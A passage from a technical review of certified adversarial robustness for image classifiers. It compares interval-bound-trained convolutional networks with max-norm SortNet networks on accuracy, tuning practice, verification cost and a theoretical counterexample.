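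At small budgets on colour images, interval training leads by 7 to 10 points in certified accuracy and by about as much in clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy of 64.41% at 2/255 is slightly above the best randomized smoothing result discussed earlier, and its guarantee is deterministic. At 8/255, SortNet leads by 5 points in certified accuracy, with about the same clean accuracy. The two are nearly tied on MNIST, even at the large budget of 0.3, so only the CIFAR-10 results support using max-norm networks at large budgets.

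Mao and colleagues didn't test any max-norm networks, so the table combines results from separate papers. The amount of computation allowed for certification also differed greatly. The verifier for the interval-trained networks could spend up to 1,000 seconds on an image, which may explain some of their lead at 2/255.

More recently, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tested whether better tuning would change the results. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, they point out that each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can be misleading. They ran 300 tuning trials per method and benchmark, and looked for networks that no other network could beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

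At small perturbation budgets, the newer methods performed better than originally reported. MTL-IBP gained about two percentage points in both clean and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, and SABR gained more than one point in both on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. SABR was generally best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

Progress on certified accuracy had stalled at 8/255. Tuning produced networks with higher clean accuracy but mostly failed to raise certified accuracy, and even plain IBP was among the best methods for some trade-offs between the two. IBP certified 29.19% in its 2018 version, 34.97% after the improvements of 2021, and 35.28% when Mao and colleagues retuned it. The best of the newer methods in their test reached only 35.41%.

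Kaulen and colleagues also found that these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this area commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, though holding out a fifth of the training images may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. It is unclear how much tuning on test images affects the max-norm results.

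Verification also takes a lot of compute. Checking the selected MTL-IBP and SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and left the comparison between methods unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing networks that take little compute to verify, which is already the main strength of Lipschitz networks.

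### Does theory explain the lead at 8/255?

Zhang and colleagues see a fundamental theoretical advantage in ℓ∞-distance nets. Such a net can certify every training image at the largest possible radius, r, half the class separation. But the theorem by Mirman and colleagues gives a dataset of three points on which IBP cannot do this for any conventional network.

However, the theorem concerns a budget equal to r, and the usual budgets are much smaller. On CIFAR-10, r is 3.4 times the budget of 8/255 and 13.5 times the budget of 2/255. Below the maximum radius, IBP can succeed on three points with a tiny network. Put points at −2, 0 and 2 on a line and label them A, B and A, so that r is 1. Let the score of B minus the score of A be

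$$g(x) = 1 - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

With a budget of 0.9, both units are off between −0.9 and 0.9, so IBP gives exactly 1 and certifies B. Between 1.1 and 2.9, the first unit is at least 0.1, so g is at most 1 − 0.1k and IBP certifies A for any k above 10. The same holds on the left. For a budget of ε, k must exceed 1/(1 − ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

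Three points on a line are a much easier case than 50,000 photographs, so the example shows only that failure at the maximum radius need not imply failure at a third of that radius.

The theorem also limits what IBP can prove, but it doesn't apply to the stronger verifiers used for the 2025 and 2026 results. Those verifiers left few cases undecided at 8/255. For the network trained with MTL-IBP, 35.41% of the images were certified and only 36.02% were still classified correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier would add less than one percentage point. The network misclassifies nearly all the remaining images, either without an attack or under one.

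The theorem already held in 2021, when the ℓ∞-distance net reached 33.30% certified accuracy and IBP reached 34.97%. Any advantage distance neurons have in principle didn't appear in the results until the new loss function improved their training.

The effect of interval training on the network is a more plausible explanation. Mao and colleagues used a local linear approximation of each network to compare the width of its IBP bounds with that of the best possible interval bounds. At small budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had very loose IBP bounds, so training had constrained them little and their certification relied mostly on the verifier. At large budgets, the bounds were much tighter, which requires strong constraints on the weights. On CIFAR-10, no interval method kept more units active at the larger budget.

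CNN7 can reach higher accuracy without interval training. After adversarial training with EDAC, it kept 42.48% accuracy under attack at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.95%. However, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within the time limit, so this network may be robust, but its robustness is almost entirely unproven. Interval training produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. This fits a weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' argument, that conventional networks with useful interval bounds are a restrictive class at large perturbation budgets. The comparison is not controlled, because SortNet also differs from CNN7 in width, loss function and training schedule.

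### What the max-norm networks give up

At 8/255, SortNet misclassifies 45.2% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images and classifies another 14.5% correctly but without certification. Misclassified images therefore account for about three quarters of the gap between its certified accuracy and 100%. The same CNN7 architecture reaches 91.27% clean accuracy with standard training.

SortNet's accuracy under attack is 41.50%, only 1.1 points above its certified accuracy, so better proofs could raise the certified accuracy only slightly. Any substantial gain has to come from a different network or better training.

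SortNet's architecture may be one reason for its low clean accuracy. It is fully connected, so it has to learn to recognise the same edge separately at every position in the image, while a convolutional network learns it once. The 2021 test of a convolutional ℓ∞-distance net was too limited to show how much clean accuracy a well-designed convolutional version could recover.

Datasets with many classes are a second weakness. On TinyImageNet, the loss function that worked well on CIFAR-10 left the plain ℓ∞-distance net with 12.57% clean accuracy and 11.04% certified accuracy. The 2021 hybrid had already reached a certified accuracy of 16.31%. SortNet with a head raised this to 18.18%, but MTL-IBP is now almost ten points higher. On 64-pixel ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best SortNet hybrid classifies only 14.79% of unchanged images correctly. Its certified accuracy of 9.54% at a perturbation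 budget of 1/255 was a record in 2022, but a classifier with such low clean accuracy has little practical use.

All certified accuracies at 8/255 are far below the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Brau and colleagues put at 74%. That is almost 34 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The two figures measure different things, since a stronger attack could lower the 74% but not the certified figure. Much of the difference also seems to come from scale. The adversarially trained CNN7 withstands attacks on 42.48% of the images, only slightly above SortNet's certified accuracy, although its clean accuracy is 24 points higher. The 74% network trained on 300 million images from a diffusion model and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers' scaling law predicts a plateau at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to approach.

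Altstidl and colleagues showed in 2024 that generated images also help certified networks, in both the Euclidean norm and the max norm. These images have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm, where researchers have used them more widely. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, closing a 34-point gap would take about seven doublings, or some 6 million images, though this is a very rough extrapolation. Brau and colleagues doubt that the gains can continue indefinitely, and more data may do less for a fully connected network that already misclassifies almost half of the unchanged test images.
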